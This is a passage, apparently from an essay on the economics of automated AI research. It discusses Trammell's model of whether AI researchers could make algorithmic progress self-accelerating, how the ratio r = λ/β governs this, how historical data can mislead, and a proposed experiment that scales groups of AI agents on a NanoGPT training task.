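The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. Nobody knows which applies to AI, because the rate at which the ceiling rises has barely been studied. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited past progress more than the ceiling did, so historical data contain little information about the ceiling. He still expects automated research to speed up progress greatly, partly because AI systems may also become better researchers individually.

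### What the human record can predict

Historical data can rule out self-sustaining acceleration more easily than they can establish it. If algorithmic efficiency had grown more slowly than the research effort behind it, r would be below 1, and progress by AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow under both Trammell's model and the standard one. An r above 1 shows only that progress would accelerate if the ceiling on parallel work rose fast enough.

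The value of r is λ/β, and β is more likely than λ to be the same for AI researchers as for people. β describes how quickly a subject runs out of easy improvements, which should depend more on the subject than on who is searching, unless AI looks in places that people ignore. λ describes crowding, which depends on how researchers divide the work, and AI systems may do this much better or much worse than people. If β is 0.5 and AI systems have the same λ as people, say 0.7, then r is 1.4 and the automated loop accelerates. If copies of the same model duplicate so much work that their λ is only 0.35, r is 0.7 and the loop slows down. Historical growth rates usually reveal only the ratio of the two parameters, so they can't show whether copies would be useful in a given field or would mostly repeat one another's work.

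Evidence about recruiting human researchers applies least to AI researchers. Visa rules, doctoral places and salaries affect how many people join the field, but not how many copies of a model a company can run on its chips. That number depends on how quickly models become cheaper to run and how much computing power the company sets aside for them.

AI also makes new data on human researchers harder to use. Suppose a company doubles its research staff in a year, AI doubles what each researcher achieves, and algorithmic efficiency rises fourfold. Research effort has also risen fourfold, so r is 1. An analyst who counts only staff would divide two doublings of efficiency by one doubling of people and get 2, wrongly suggesting that automated research could sustain its own acceleration. Estimates from before about 2025 mostly avoid this error, but later ones need to measure the work AI does.

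Trammell proposes measuring the returns to AI researchers directly. An experimenter could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and record how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would show how many agents the task can use. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number rises.
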